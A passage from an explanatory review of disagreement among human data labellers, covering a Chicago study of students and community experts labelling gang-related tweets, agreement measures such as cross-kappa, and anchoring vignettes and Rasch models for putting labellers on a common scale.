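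Some of the students' disagreements had simpler explanations. They disagreed about substance use in four of the seven tweets containing "asl", which here meant "as hell", and conversations with them showed that they sometimes misunderstood it. They also disagreed on five of the nine tweets containing "dm" (direct message), perhaps because one of them wondered what the private conversation would be about. One student applied the lean label on the basis of a Styrofoam cup, but the other needed more evidence. A glossary would clear up the meaning of "asl", but resolving the disagreement over the cup requires deciding how much evidence the label needs.

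### What the interviews added

The statistics show where people disagreed but not how they read the tweets. To find out, a researcher interviewed each of the two experts separately for 30 to 45 minutes about 40 tweets. Twenty of the tweets were the same for both experts, so the interviews covered 60 in all, about a tenth of the disagreements. On some of these tweets one expert had disagreed with everyone else, and on others the experts had agreed with each other but not with the students.

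The experts mentioned many details that the list of nine objects did not include. For example, the card made in prison led one of them to label a tweet as loss. Both experts thought that a photograph of people queuing outside a house showed a place that sold drugs. Blandfort and colleagues report that disagreements arose most often because the experts recognised someone in the image, or knew the person's gang or whether they had died or gone to prison. A statistical test is unlikely to find such details even if someone adds them to the list, because each card, house or face may appear only once or twice.

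The interviews also showed that "hand gesture" was too broad a category. It combined signs of allegiance with signs of contempt, and it included raised middle fingers, which the students considered disrespectful and the experts considered neutral. The students would have been the ones to see aggression in those cases, which were exceptions, since the experts were the ones who saw it in 95% of the conflicts over gestures.

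However, the experts gave their reasons only after choosing their labels. They had also labelled quickly, returning the whole dataset within 48 hours on average, which may explain the slips they admitted to. The paper describes no interviews with the students about the same 60 tweets, so we know much less about what the students missed.

### Predicting where people will disagree

If certain objects reliably divide the groups, a program could find the tweets that most need an expert's attention. Patton and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, a simple model that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. They trained the model to predict whether the students and experts would disagree about any of the three labels, using the tweets labelled first for training and the rest for testing.

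Using only the objects in the images, the model reached an F1 of about 0.55 after 50 tweets, compared with about 0.25 for a system that was given the number of tweets that caused disagreement but picked them at random. Words made the predictions worse because there were 500 of them and few tweets to learn from, so the model picked up coincidences in the training data that did not hold for new tweets.

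The comparison with 0.25 makes the model look better than it is, because flagging every tweet would score 0.40. A rule that flagged every image with a hand gesture would score about 0.52 for conflicts over aggression alone. That isn't quite the same task, but it suggests that the model may mainly have learned that hand gestures cause disagreement, which is still a useful finding from 50 tweets.

The model also relied on objects marked by hand. Blandfort and colleagues' detection software was much less reliable on the Twitter images, with an average precision of 0.28 for hand gestures and 0.13 for handguns, where 1 is perfect. Those detectors date from 2018, and current ones would probably do better. The main difficulty for software is distinguishing one local hand sign from another.

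Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained models to predict disagreement from text, using three large collections of posts that people had rated for offensiveness, hate speech or toxicity. The predicted and actual spread of ratings correlated at about 0.3 to 0.45. The models reached an F1 of roughly 0.6 to 0.75 at identifying posts with any disagreement in the first two collections, and 0.92 in the third. But people disagreed about roughly 85% of the posts in the third, so flagging every post would also have scored 0.92.

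Zhang and Çöltekin also wanted to find posts that split people into opposing camps. They measured this with an opposition index:

opposition = 2 × the smaller of (share of low ratings, share of high ratings) × (1 − share of middle ratings)

If half of the labellers choose "not offensive" and half choose "offensive", the index is 1. If 40% choose each and 20% choose "maybe", it is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.64. The models recognised posts with no opposition fairly well, but predicted only about 0.4 for posts whose true index was close to 1. Such posts were rare in the training data, and a stray rating or two can make opposition look greater than it is. Zhang and Çöltekin add that some splits may come from people's experiences or ideology, which a model can't infer from the text. Their models used a small text encoder, so stronger ones might do better, but no model can learn from a photograph and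 caption alone which labellers grew up on the poster's street.

### How far to trust the comparison

The study's greatest weakness is that it had only four labellers. If expertise made no difference, the two experts would still have the two highest label rates for aggression one time in six by chance. The published confidence intervals show how much the results might change with different tweets, but not with different labellers. The two experts' rates, 13.4% and 20.3%, also differed significantly, so another pair from the same neighbourhood could have produced a much larger or smaller gap between the two groups.

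*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of attitudes towards reclaimed language, similarly objects that comparing insiders with outsiders tends to treat all insiders as if they thought alike. The study also cites research in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, which suggests that experts will not always see more harm.

Another problem is that the researchers checked 509 words and objects for three labels and three pairings, which makes 4,581 tests of the disagreement rate alone. Many of the words were rare. If "asl" had no effect, the students would still disagree on at least four of the seven tweets about once in 1,800 tries, so chance could produce two or three results as extreme in 4,500 tests of words. For "asl", the conversations with the students make a real misunderstanding likely. The experts disagreed about aggression in seven of the ten tweets with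 "neva", a spelling of "never", and the paper doesn't explain why. The dataset includes up to 20 tweets from each user, so one person with unusual spelling could have written most of the ten. The experts may then have disagreed about that person instead of the word.

The result for hand gestures rests on 572 tweets and can't plausibly be due to chance, but it is only a correlation. People who make hand signs for a photograph usually show their faces, and the experts often recognised faces. Some images may also have included both a gesture and a gun. The researchers tested each object separately, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the disagreement came from the gesture itself. Comparing images of the same people with and without a gesture would help isolate its effect.

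*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) applies a more careful version of this analysis to four large collections of ratings for offensive, hateful or toxic language. Like Saakyan and colleagues' model of safety ratings, its statistical models account for how each labeller tends to rate and how each text tends to be rated, so one severe person or one shocking post is less likely to look like a group difference. The models estimate the effects of labellers' characteristics, features of the language, and combinations of the two, such as age and hateful words. Because there can be more than 5,000 possible effects, the method pulls small and uncertain ones towards zero.

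Some combinations still had an effect after this treatment. In one collection, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. But age, gender and other characteristics no longer had an effect by themselves in that collection, although an earlier analysis had found some. Maurer and colleagues suspect that the results may differ because the later analysis allowed for each labeller's general tendency. The Chicago study has two people in each group, so it can hardly separate an individual's tendency from the group's.

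Larger groups don't guarantee stable results either. Maurer and colleagues split more than 4,000 labellers into two equal groups with similar backgrounds and analysed their ratings of the same texts. Only about half of the effects that passed the cut-off did so in both groups. Some of the others may have narrowly missed it in one group, but a list of words from a single group of labellers still needs checking with another.

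They also found a false effect in a collection where different people had labelled different texts. Texts with a lot of slang, misspellings and other non-standard words had by coincidence gone to more Hindu labellers, who tended to rate them as not hateful. This made Hindu labellers appear to react differently to such words. That could not have happened in Chicago, where all four people labelled every tweet. Projects that compare groups should also have everyone label the same items, or at least a shared subset.

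### Why the experts saw more aggression

Patton and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The experts may have applied the label more readily to keep their community safe, since someone they know could die if they missed a real threat. The students may have been reluctant to use it because they didn't want to reinforce stereotypes about a marginalised community.

Caution is a plausible explanation, especially as one of the experts worked in violence prevention. However, the gap was about 38 percentage points for tweets with a hand gesture and only about 7 for the rest, so caution alone could explain it only if it applied mainly to gestures. The experts' knowledge of local signs explains this pattern more directly, though people may be most cautious about signs that could mean several things.

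The evidence for the second explanation is weaker. Students who wanted to avoid stereotypes should also have been reluctant to label substance use. But with the misprint corrected, the students gave that label slightly more often than the experts did, including in nearly all of the conflicts over joints. They may have worried more about calling someone aggressive, or followed the definition of substance use despite their misgivings, but the labels are not evidence for either.

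Baseline readings could help separate these explanations. If a student wrote "friends posing for a photo" where an expert wrote "insulting a rival gang", they would have read the gesture differently. If both wrote "insulting a rival gang" but only the expert chose "aggression", the student would have understood the gesture but been more reluctant to apply the label. An analyst could also use the readings to divide "hand gesture" into signs of allegiance, signs of contempt and middle fingers, and test each separately.

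The researchers could collect readings for a random sample of 100 tweets with hand gestures rather than for every tweet. Each of the four labellers would write a short note on each tweet before choosing a label, making 400 notes in total. At the disagreement rate in this study, the two groups would disagree on about 42 of these tweets. That should be enough to show whether the students usually missed the meaning of a gesture or usually understood it and chose a different label.

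## Does a gap between groups reflect a different reading, a different standard or a mistake?

Most datasets contain no notes on how labellers read each item, so an analyst has to work out the cause of a gap from the labels and perhaps a small follow-up study. The groups may have read the items differently. They may have read them the same way but applied different standards, with one group needing stronger evidence before giving a label. Or one group may have made more mistakes.

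Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of labelling problems, which need different remedies. The last column lists evidence that would point to each one.

| Source | What is wrong | Remedy | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The labeller did not follow the instructions | Retrain, give feedback or remove labels | The labeller gives a different answer on a second look |
| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the answer | Rewrite the instructions or the labels | Disagreement falls under a clearer rule |
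| Impossibility | The item does not contain enough information | Prepare the data differently or drop the item | People say they can't label it, or agree once they see more context |
| Subjectivity | The answer depends on values, beliefs or assumptions | Clarify the rule, or keep several answers if the project wants people's own views | People repeat their answers and still differ under a clear rule |
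| Identity | The labeller is not the kind of person the project needs | Change who does the labelling | Records of who did the work |

Misdiagnosing a gap can hurt the labellers. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated low agreement as a sign of errors and refused to pay large numbers of workers, although disagreement on that scale more often means the task is unclear or impossible.

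An item can be impossible for one group to label and easy for another. The photograph of the hand sign contains enough information for someone who knows the sign, but not for a student from outside the neighbourhood. Harvey and colleagues recommend adding a "cannot be labelled" option. If the students used it much more than the experts, that would reveal the difference, but it would not catch a student who confidently misreads the sign.

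Labels may contain no sign that they came from the wrong source. For example, if a project wants to know what people prefer and some workers paste in a chatbot's choices, the answers may still look sensible.

### Agreement within groups and across them

If group membership matters, people should agree more with their own group than with the other one. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, adapted Cohen's kappa to measure this, using only pairs of labels that contain one label from each group:

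cross-kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement between the groups / expected disagreement between the groups)

Suppose two groups decide which of 100 photographs are threats, and everyone agrees perfectly with their own group. Here are two ways in which the groups could disagree about 20 photographs:

| | Threats for group 1 | Threats for group 2 | Threats for both | Expected disagreement | Cross-kappa |
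|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group sees more threats | 10 | 30 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Each group sees different threats | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

In the first case, expected disagreement is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.34, so cross-kappa is 1 − 0.20 / 0.34, or about 0.41. The two scores are nearly the same, but the direction of disagreement is +1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A difference in standards alone can't explain the second case, because each group finds threats where the other finds none. The first case could reflect a difference in standards, or group 1 might have missed the meaning of 20 photographs, as the students in Chicago seem to have done with hand signs.

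Real groups also disagree internally, which lowers cross-kappa even if the groups don't differ. Wong and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the typical agreement within the groups:

normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(kappa within group 1 × kappa within group 2)

A value near 1 means the groups agree with each other about as well as their internal agreement allows. The researchers applied the measure to four million judgments of facial expressions in videos, made by labellers in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur.

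| Emotion | Cities | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Contentment | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Awe | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

People in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur each had a fairly consistent idea of contentment, but the two ideas had nothing in common. Kuala Lumpur seems to be the exception, since the normalised score for Mexico City and Budapest was 0.85. Its labellers may have seen something different in the faces or understood the word differently. Wong and colleagues also warn that unusually high agreement within a group can come from collusion or from instructions that are too simple. For awe, the low cross-kappa mostly reflects low agreement within each city, but the normalised score of 0.69 comes from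 dividing one small number by another, and the researchers had not yet worked out confidence intervals for the measure.

In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) used a simpler measure, the ratio of agreement within a group to agreement with everyone outside it. A ratio of 1 means that group membership makes no difference. They applied it to safety ratings from 104 people who each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. To check whether a ratio could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculated it.

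Age and gender alone had no significant effect, but some combinations of race and gender did. White men had a ratio of 0.218 / 0.173, or 1.26. Asian women had a ratio of 0.073 / 0.134, or about 0.54, which means they agreed with outsiders more than with one another, so it would have been a mistake to treat them as a group with a shared view of safety. However, each of these two groups had only nine people.

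Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the white men's cohesion to their strong preference for "safe". They chose it nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often in the whole dataset. That suggests a more lenient standard, but the men could also have read some conversations differently. The researchers acknowledge that they can't use their method to explain why groups differ or to distinguish useful disagreement from disagreement caused by poor training.

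### Splitting up the variation

Multilevel models estimate how much of the variation in ratings comes from items, people and groups. Saakyan and colleagues' model of safety ratings allowed for items and people. To distinguish standards from readings, an analyst also needs a term for the group and one for the combination of group and item:

rating = overall average + item + group + person + group × item + remainder

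Suppose group A gives two posts average harm ratings of 4 and 2, while group B gives them 3 and 1. Group A rates both posts one point higher, so the group term accounts for the whole gap, which suggests that the groups apply different standards. If group B had instead given 2 and 4, the groups would have the same overall average and the group × item term would account for the whole difference, which would suggest that they read the posts differently.

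The person term keeps one severe labeller from making a whole group look severe, provided that each group has several people.

A difference in standards can look like a difference in reading. If everyone gives a death threat the highest rating, a more severe group can only show its severity on milder posts, so the gap will seem to depend on the item. Item response models, which estimate where each labeller puts the boundaries between grades, handle this better. The remainder also combines careless slips with each person's own reading of a particular item, and the two can be separated only if the same person labels the item again.

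### Asking the same person twice

Suppose a labeller has a settled view of every post but accidentally gives the wrong yes-or-no label with probability e. The two labels will differ if the labeller slips on exactly one of the two occasions:

chance of contradicting oneself = 2 × e × (1 − e)

If someone labels the same posts twice, choosing between two labels and slipping at random 5% of the time, they will contradict themselves on 9.5% of posts. Two people who read every post the same way and slip equally often will also disagree on 9.5%. The rate at which people contradict themselves is therefore an estimate of how much disagreement slips alone would cause.

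Suppose labellers contradict themselves on 10% of repeated posts, disagree with members of their own group on 12%, and disagree with the other group on 25%. Slips could account for 10 points of the 25, and personal differences for perhaps another 2. The remaining 13 points need an explanation that involves the groups. If labellers disagreed with the other group on only 13% of posts, there would be hardly any gap to explain.

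If people remember their first answers, slips will look rarer than they are. A researcher told Harvey and colleagues that labellers' understanding of a concept changes as they work, which was a reason to repeat items, especially on subjective tasks.

Repeat labelling can't detect a stable misunderstanding. A student who misunderstands "asl" will probably make the same mistake both times. Harvey and colleagues also suggest using repeats to distinguish ambiguity from subjectivity, which may work if unclear instructions make people waver. But someone who has settled on their own interpretation of an unclear rule will repeat their answers as reliably as someone with a firm opinion, so rewriting the rule is a better test.

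### Reasons that other people can judge

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the dataset with a two-month gap, which Chew and colleagues analysed. Its purpose was to separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement. For 500 pairs of sentences, four labellers chose whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote 1,933 explanations for their choices. They later made 7,732 judgments of whether a label made sense given its explanation. The paper counts a label as legitimate variation if the reason for it is valid, and as an error otherwise.

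In the second round, the labellers judged explanations without knowing who had written them. If a labeller rejects their own earlier explanation, the label was probably a mistake. If the others accept an explanation for a label they didn't choose, the item probably has more than one reasonable answer.

The judges also need relevant knowledge, because four outsiders could all approve "he is mocking a dead rival" as a reason for labelling the hand sign a threat without knowing what the sign means. In a comparison of two groups, members of both should judge the reasons. If the students withdraw their label once the experts explain the sign, they had misread it. If both groups accept the same reading and still disagree on the label, their standards differ.

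Researchers can also look for reasons themselves by examining the items that people disagree about. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, studied 450 sentence pairs of the same kind, each labelled by 100 people. They chose pairs on which only three of five earlier labellers had agreed. They sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories, grouped into three classes.

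The most common class was uncertainty about what the sentences meant. In one example, a speaker complains that a place is not large enough because it only holds about 40,000 people. Three of the original five labellers thought it followed that the place "doesn't hold many people", and two saw a contradiction. They presumably all understood the number but disagreed about what counts as "many".

Other disagreements came from gaps in the guidelines. In one example, the text says that the father of Nur Jahan, a Mughal emperor's wife, served as prime minister, and a second sentence says that her husband held that post. The two contradict each other only if they refer to the same term of office, and the instructions didn't specify whether to assume that. Of the 100 labellers, 24 thought the second sentence followed from the text, 45 chose neutral and 31 saw a contradiction.

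The third class was the labellers' own habits, such as ignoring small additions. When a sentence repeated a fact from the first text but added "said the report", 97 of 100 people accepted that it followed from that text, although the text mentioned no report. Strictly speaking, those 97 were wrong, but checking whether labellers agreed would have missed the error because nearly all of them made it.

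About 68% of the causes of disagreement that Jiang and de Marneffe assigned concerned meaning, 20% the guidelines and 12% the labellers' habits. These shares apply only to contested pairs. The researchers inferred the causes from the sentences without asking the labellers, and they concede that it is hard to know what the labellers had in mind.

### Changing the definition and not the people

If a new definition changes the labels while everything else stays the same, the definition is responsible. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect with 354 people in the United States. Each person read six news articles and rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they agreed that each article contained linguistic, gender, political and context bias. For each kind of bias, the researchers defined three concepts, each in a short and a long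 version, which made 24 definitions in all. They randomly gave each person one definition for each kind of bias.

The concept a definition focused on affected ratings most for linguistic bias. The average rating was 3.77 when the definition was about word choice, 3.40 when it was about how grammar presents who is responsible for an action, and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. For gender bias, a definition about how visible women and men are gave an average of 2.33, while the other two gave 2.02 and 2.03. The largest differences for political and context bias were about 0.2 points. Longer definitions raised the ratings for linguistic bias by about a quarter of a point but had no clear effect on ratings for the other types of bias.

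The smaller effects may not be real. Each person gave six ratings under the same definition, and the analysis allowed for differences between articles but not for differences in how severely people rate. If severity accounted for a quarter of the variation, the roughly 2,100 ratings for each kind of bias would be only as informative as about 940 independent ones. The results for linguistic and gender bias would probably still hold, but those for political and context bias might not.

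Wessel and colleagues also report that the effects of political orientation and attitudes to gender were no larger than 0.10 points. If that limit applies to each step on their eight-point political scale, as is usual in this kind of analysis, the ratings of the most liberal and most conservative people could still differ by up to 0.7 points. So the finding doesn't rule out a political gap nearly as large as the biggest effect of a definition.

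People who shared a definition also often disagreed. Agreement (alpha) was 0.56 for political bias but only 0.11 to 0.18 for the other kinds. More confident people gave more extreme ratings, so confidence is not a good guide to which label is right. The researchers repeated the experiment with four language models, whose ratings usually shifted more between definitions than people's did. For gender bias, the largest shift was 0.34 points for people and 0.96 for GPT-4o. Testing a new definition on a model is cheap, but it may exaggerate how much the wording will affect people's ratings.

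This experiment exposes a weakness in the Chicago comparison, where the students had the project's training and the experts used their own definitions. So neighbourhood knowledge alone may not explain the gap in their labels. Having the experts relabel some of the tweets under the students' definitions would have helped to separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of the definitions.

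Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, had people from four demographic groups label arguments in the same documents under four different guidelines. The gaps between groups varied widely from one guideline to another. Task complexity didn't explain this variation, which the researchers attribute to characteristics of the groups that sociologists had already described. They used only a small number of texts, but the result is a good reason to assume that a gap found under one guideline is specific to it until somebody tests another.

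### Political knowledge and vague sentences

van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, varied how clear the text was. They showed sentences about party politics to about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and another 2,000 in the United States. Some sentences stated a position, such as "Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult". Others were vague, such as "Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders". Half of the design replaced the party's name with "X". People had to say whether the party was in favour, against or took no stance, or that they didn't know.

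Nearly everyone labelled the clear sentences correctly. Most people gave the vague ones a position that the words did not state, usually "against". Whether that was a mistake depends on the scoring rule. Under the strict scoring the researchers had planned, only "no stance" was correct for a vague sentence. They later added a more lenient scoring, which accepted either "in favour" or "against" for three of the four vague sentences.

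People's ideological distance from the party made no meaningful difference overall. It had small effects on their answers for the vague sentences, but the effects varied by country and scoring. In the Netherlands, people far from the party were about ten percentage points more likely than those close to it to give the strictly correct answer. In the United States, they were about five points less likely to be correct under the lenient scoring.

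Van der Velden and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the effect of political knowledge, so it needs another test. They write in their introduction that more knowledgeable people were more likely to infer a position from vague sentences. Yet their results show no such effect under either scoring, and they conclude that the hypothesis was not supported but then describe "a clear effect of political knowledge". Only the Dutch experiment had a published plan, which covered only the strict scoring.

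Hiding the party's name did not reliably remove the effects of ideology or knowledge. But in an unplanned analysis, it made people less likely to find a position in a vague sentence (80% compared with 85%). Some people who saw the name seem to have used what they knew about the party to complete the sentence. Van der Velden and colleagues think this is a problem for research on what a writer is saying, but not for research on how audiences understand it.

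### The same votes for different reasons

Even a dataset that keeps the share of votes for each label can hide why people disagreed. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, studied labels for passages from *The Old Man and the Sea*, where each labeller could choose up to three emotions. They give three ways in which the votes for a passage could come out the same:

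| Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 | Labeller 3 | Vote for fear | Vote for anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and anticipation | Fear | No emotion | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Fear | Fear | Anticipation | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Fear and anticipation | Fear | Left blank | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In the top row, one person sees both emotions. In the middle row, two people see fear and the third sees anticipation instead. In the bottom row, the third labeller gave no answer, and the votes match only because the project counted the blank as "no". If it left the blank out, fear would get every vote and anticipation half.

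One of the three labellers in the study had labelled only 184 of the 1,677 passages. That person's agreement with one colleague, measured as an average F1, was 0.08 over the whole text but 0.39 over those 184 passages. The other two labellers also agreed more with each other on those passages, which may have been easier, so the second figure isn't a corrected version of the first.

Some people also apply more labels than others. Öhman and colleagues compared 76 labellers of online comments with others who had labelled the same comments. Most chose about as many emotions as the others did, but one person chose nearly two more per comment. A small group that included this person would seem to see more of almost every emotion.

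In a third dataset, raters scored each emotion from 0 to 3, so the researchers could separate disagreement about whether an emotion was present from disagreement about its strength. Raters disagreed much more about whether fear was present than about whether anger was (average entropy 0.46 compared with 0.22). Among those who thought an emotion was present, the spread of strength ratings was similar for all six emotions. A project could ask about threats in the same way, first whether the post contains one and then how serious it is. Disagreement on the first question would suggest different readings, and disagreement only on the second would suggest different standards.

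### Choosing the next check

Öhman and colleagues call their patterns "signatures" because none of them proves a cause. The diagnoses below need the same caution, and several may be true of one dataset.

| Pattern in the labels | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| People contradict themselves almost as often as they disagree with the other group | Slips | Shorten the sessions and repeat some items |
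| Agreement is low both within and across groups | An unclear rule or too little information | Rewrite the rule and add a "cannot be labelled" option |
| Each group agrees internally, and each gives the label to items that the other does not | Different readings | Collect baseline readings of the disputed items from both groups |
| One group gives the label more often for nearly every kind of item | Different standards | Compare the groups on shared reference examples |
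| One group gives the label more often, but mainly for one word or object | The other group misses a meaning, or weighs that feature differently | Collect baseline readings, then explain the context and have both groups label again |
| The gap changes a lot under a new definition | The groups were applying different rules | Give both groups the same definition and repeat a sample |
| The gap remains under a clear rule with shared context, and each group accepts the other's reasons | Different values | Decide whose judgment the dataset should represent |
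| One group leaves many blanks or chooses more labels for each item | Missing answers or different labelling habits | Separate blanks from "no" and compare people on the same items |
| The labels look normal, but the labellers are not the people the project wanted | Identity | Check the recruitment records and have the intended group label a sample |

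## Can shared reference examples put labellers on one scale?

Suppose two groups read posts the same way, but one of them gives higher ratings for harm. An analyst can detect this by having everyone rate the same few reference examples, and can then use the differences to adjust the other ratings. Survey researchers developed this method for questions about people's own lives. It is easy to adapt to labelling, but it depends on everyone reading the examples alike, and analysts often don't know whether they do.

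### Anchoring vignettes

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, call shared reference examples anchoring vignettes. They asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". On average, people in China reported more say, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election.

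The researchers had also asked everyone to rate five invented people who lacked clean drinking water, ranging from Alison, whose candidate was about to win an election on the issue, to Moses, who couldn't vote and suffered in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated themselves below Moses. When the researchers compared each respondent's self-rating with their ratings of the invented people, the ranking of the two countries reversed.

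The same calculation works for posts. Here, three labellers rate one post and two reference examples for harm, from 1 to 5:

| | Milder example | Worse example | Post | Position of the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 (between the examples) |
| Labeller 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 (between the examples) |
| Labeller 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 (above both) |

A post gets position 1 if it is below the milder example, 2 if it is level with it, 3 if it is between the two, 4 if it is level with the worse example and 5 if it is above both. In general, n examples give 2n + 1 positions. Labellers 1 and 2 gave the post raw scores two points apart but placed it in the same position, so their disagreement comes from how they use the scale. Labellers 1 and 3 both gave the post a 4, but labeller 3 considers it worse than either example.

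The adjustment can't recover distinctions that the scale prevented a labeller from making. Labeller 1 has already given the worse example a 5, so they can't rate any post higher. Labeller 2 has the same problem at the bottom of the scale. A project should therefore avoid extreme examples or use a scale with more grades.

AXLE also starts with a short story, but nobody rates it, so it can't show how people use a scale.

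### Two assumptions

The method assumes that each person uses the scale in the same way for the examples as for everything else (response consistency). It also assumes that everyone perceives an example as showing the same level of whatever the scale measures, apart from random error (vignette equivalence).

Surveys sometimes violate the first assumption. Grol-Prokopczyk (2014), in *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies*, describes health research in which older people seemed to ignore an instruction to imagine the people in the vignettes as their own age, and judged them by the standards for someone younger. After the adjustment, health no longer appeared to decline with age, which is hard to believe.

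Labellers have an advantage here over people who rate themselves and a stranger, because a post and an example post are more alike. But labellers might take more care over the examples if they recognise them as a test, or their standards might drift after rating the examples. Mixing the examples in with the other posts would reduce both problems.

The second assumption is harder to satisfy. King and colleagues considered describing a healthy person as someone who could run 20 kilometres. In interviews, some people in sub-Saharan Africa said that anyone who would consider running that far must be peculiar or mentally ill, and so less healthy than someone who could run only five. From the ratings alone, a researcher might have concluded that these people had unusually high standards for health.

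As Grol-Prokopczyk explains, a statistical model can't let people's standards and their understanding of the vignettes both vary, because the same ratings would fit either explanation. The analyst has to assume that one of them is constant or find other evidence.

### When groups read an example differently

Suppose an outsider and someone from the neighbourhood use a five-point threat scale in the same way. The project's reference examples are a photograph of a birthday party and the photograph of the hand sign. The post whose ratings are to be adjusted is a plain insult, which both rate 3.

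| | Birthday party | Hand sign | Insult | Adjusted position of the insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 (between the examples) |
| Neighbour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 (above both) |

The two labellers agreed about the insult, but the adjustment created a gap of two positions between them because they read the hand sign differently. The usual test of vignette equivalence would miss this because it checks whether people put the examples in the expected order, and both rated the birthday party below the hand sign.

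Baseline readings of the examples would show when labellers interpret them differently. If the outsider writes "he is mocking a dead rival" and the neighbour writes "he is grieving for a friend", the project should replace the example. If both write the same thing but give it different ratings, the difference in ratings is better evidence that they use the scale differently. With six examples and two groups of 20 labellers, this would take 240 short notes. The notes could still miss some differences, because two people could both write "insulting a rival gang" while one imagines a shooting and the other imagines teenage bluster.

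Replacing disputed examples can also make the reference set less like the posts that need adjusting. The examples that everyone reads the same way will tend to be explicit threats and harmless chat, while the posts may be full of local signs and slang. A group that is strict about explicit threats isn't necessarily strict about gestures.

### Evidence from surveys

The best evidence for vignettes comes from a case where researchers could check the answer. King and colleagues asked people in China and Slovakia how much difficulty they had recognising someone across the road, and gave half of them an eye test. On average, the Chinese respondents saw as well at 6 metres as a person with normal vision sees at 10.8 metres, compared with 8.0 metres for the Slovakians. A standard analysis of the survey answers found no significant difference between the countries. With vignettes, the analysis correctly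 found that the Chinese respondents had worse vision. The researchers had no such test for political say, so people in the two countries in that comparison may have understood Moses's situation differently.

People often fail to rank vignettes as the researchers expect. In *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* (2018), 423 people in Rwanda and 143 in the Philippines rated three invented people for each of five personality traits. These are the results for the traits with the most and fewest expected rankings in Rwanda:

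| Trait and country | Expected order | Ties | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness, Philippines | 72% | 18% | 10% |
| Conscientiousness, Rwanda | 66% | 30% | 4% |
| Openness, Philippines | 49% | 41% | 10% |
| Openness, Rwanda | 26% | 51% | 23% |

The researchers calculated these figures after removing participants who consistently misordered the vignettes. The middle vignette for openness may partly explain the figures, because it described an imaginative woman who preferred routine work, and people could reasonably disagree about how open-minded she was.

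Ties and wrong orders make the adjusted positions less precise. If a labeller rates two examples and a post 3, the post's position could be 2, 3 or 4. If they rate the milder example 4, the worse one 2 and the post 3, the post's position could be anything from 1 to 5. The personality researchers chose the lowest possible position in such cases, which gives a definite number but no new information.

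After the adjustment, answers to different questions about the same trait became much more consistent, with reliability rising from 0.32–0.76 to 0.80–0.92. The figures overstate the improvement, because the adjustment compares all of a person's answers about a trait with the same three vignette ratings. If someone rates those vignettes carelessly, all the adjusted answers shift together and appear more consistent. The researchers had predicted that adjusted scores would be more closely related to life satisfaction and bad behaviour at school or work, but the correlations with life satisfaction hardly changed and those with bad behaviour became weaker.

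Vignettes may be more useful for finding out whether an adjustment is needed at all. Lin and Lee (2023), in *Anchoring Vignettes as a Diagnostic Tool for Cross-National (in)Comparability of Survey Measures*, calculate how much of the variation in vignette ratings depends on country:

share due to country = (country + country × vignette) / (country + country × vignette + vignette)

Each term is an amount of variation. "Country" covers a country's general tendency to rate higher or lower, "country × vignette" the differences between countries that affect only some vignettes, and "vignette" the differences between the vignettes themselves. The share was 0.903 for political say in China and Mexico, but only 0.112 when people in nine European countries placed invented parties on a left-right scale, and between 0.011 and 0.069 in four other datasets.

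The share depends partly on the choice of vignettes. If they are all similar, the vignette term is small and any difference between countries looks large. In King and colleagues' statistical model, Alison was only 0.66 units above Moses, while the boundary between "no say" and "little say" was 1.06 units lower in China than in Mexico. A labelling project should also report the first two terms separately, to help distinguish different standards from different readings.

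### Estimating severity with a Rasch model

In a large project, people usually label different items, so their average ratings are a poor guide to how severely each person rates. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) notes that someone with an unusual average may have judged every image correctly but received an unusual set of images.

The many-facet Rasch model deals with this by estimating the level of each item and the severity of each labeller together. It belongs to a family called item response models, which educational researchers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form for labelling, the model is:

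log(chance of grade k / chance of grade k − 1) = item level − labeller severity − difficulty of step k

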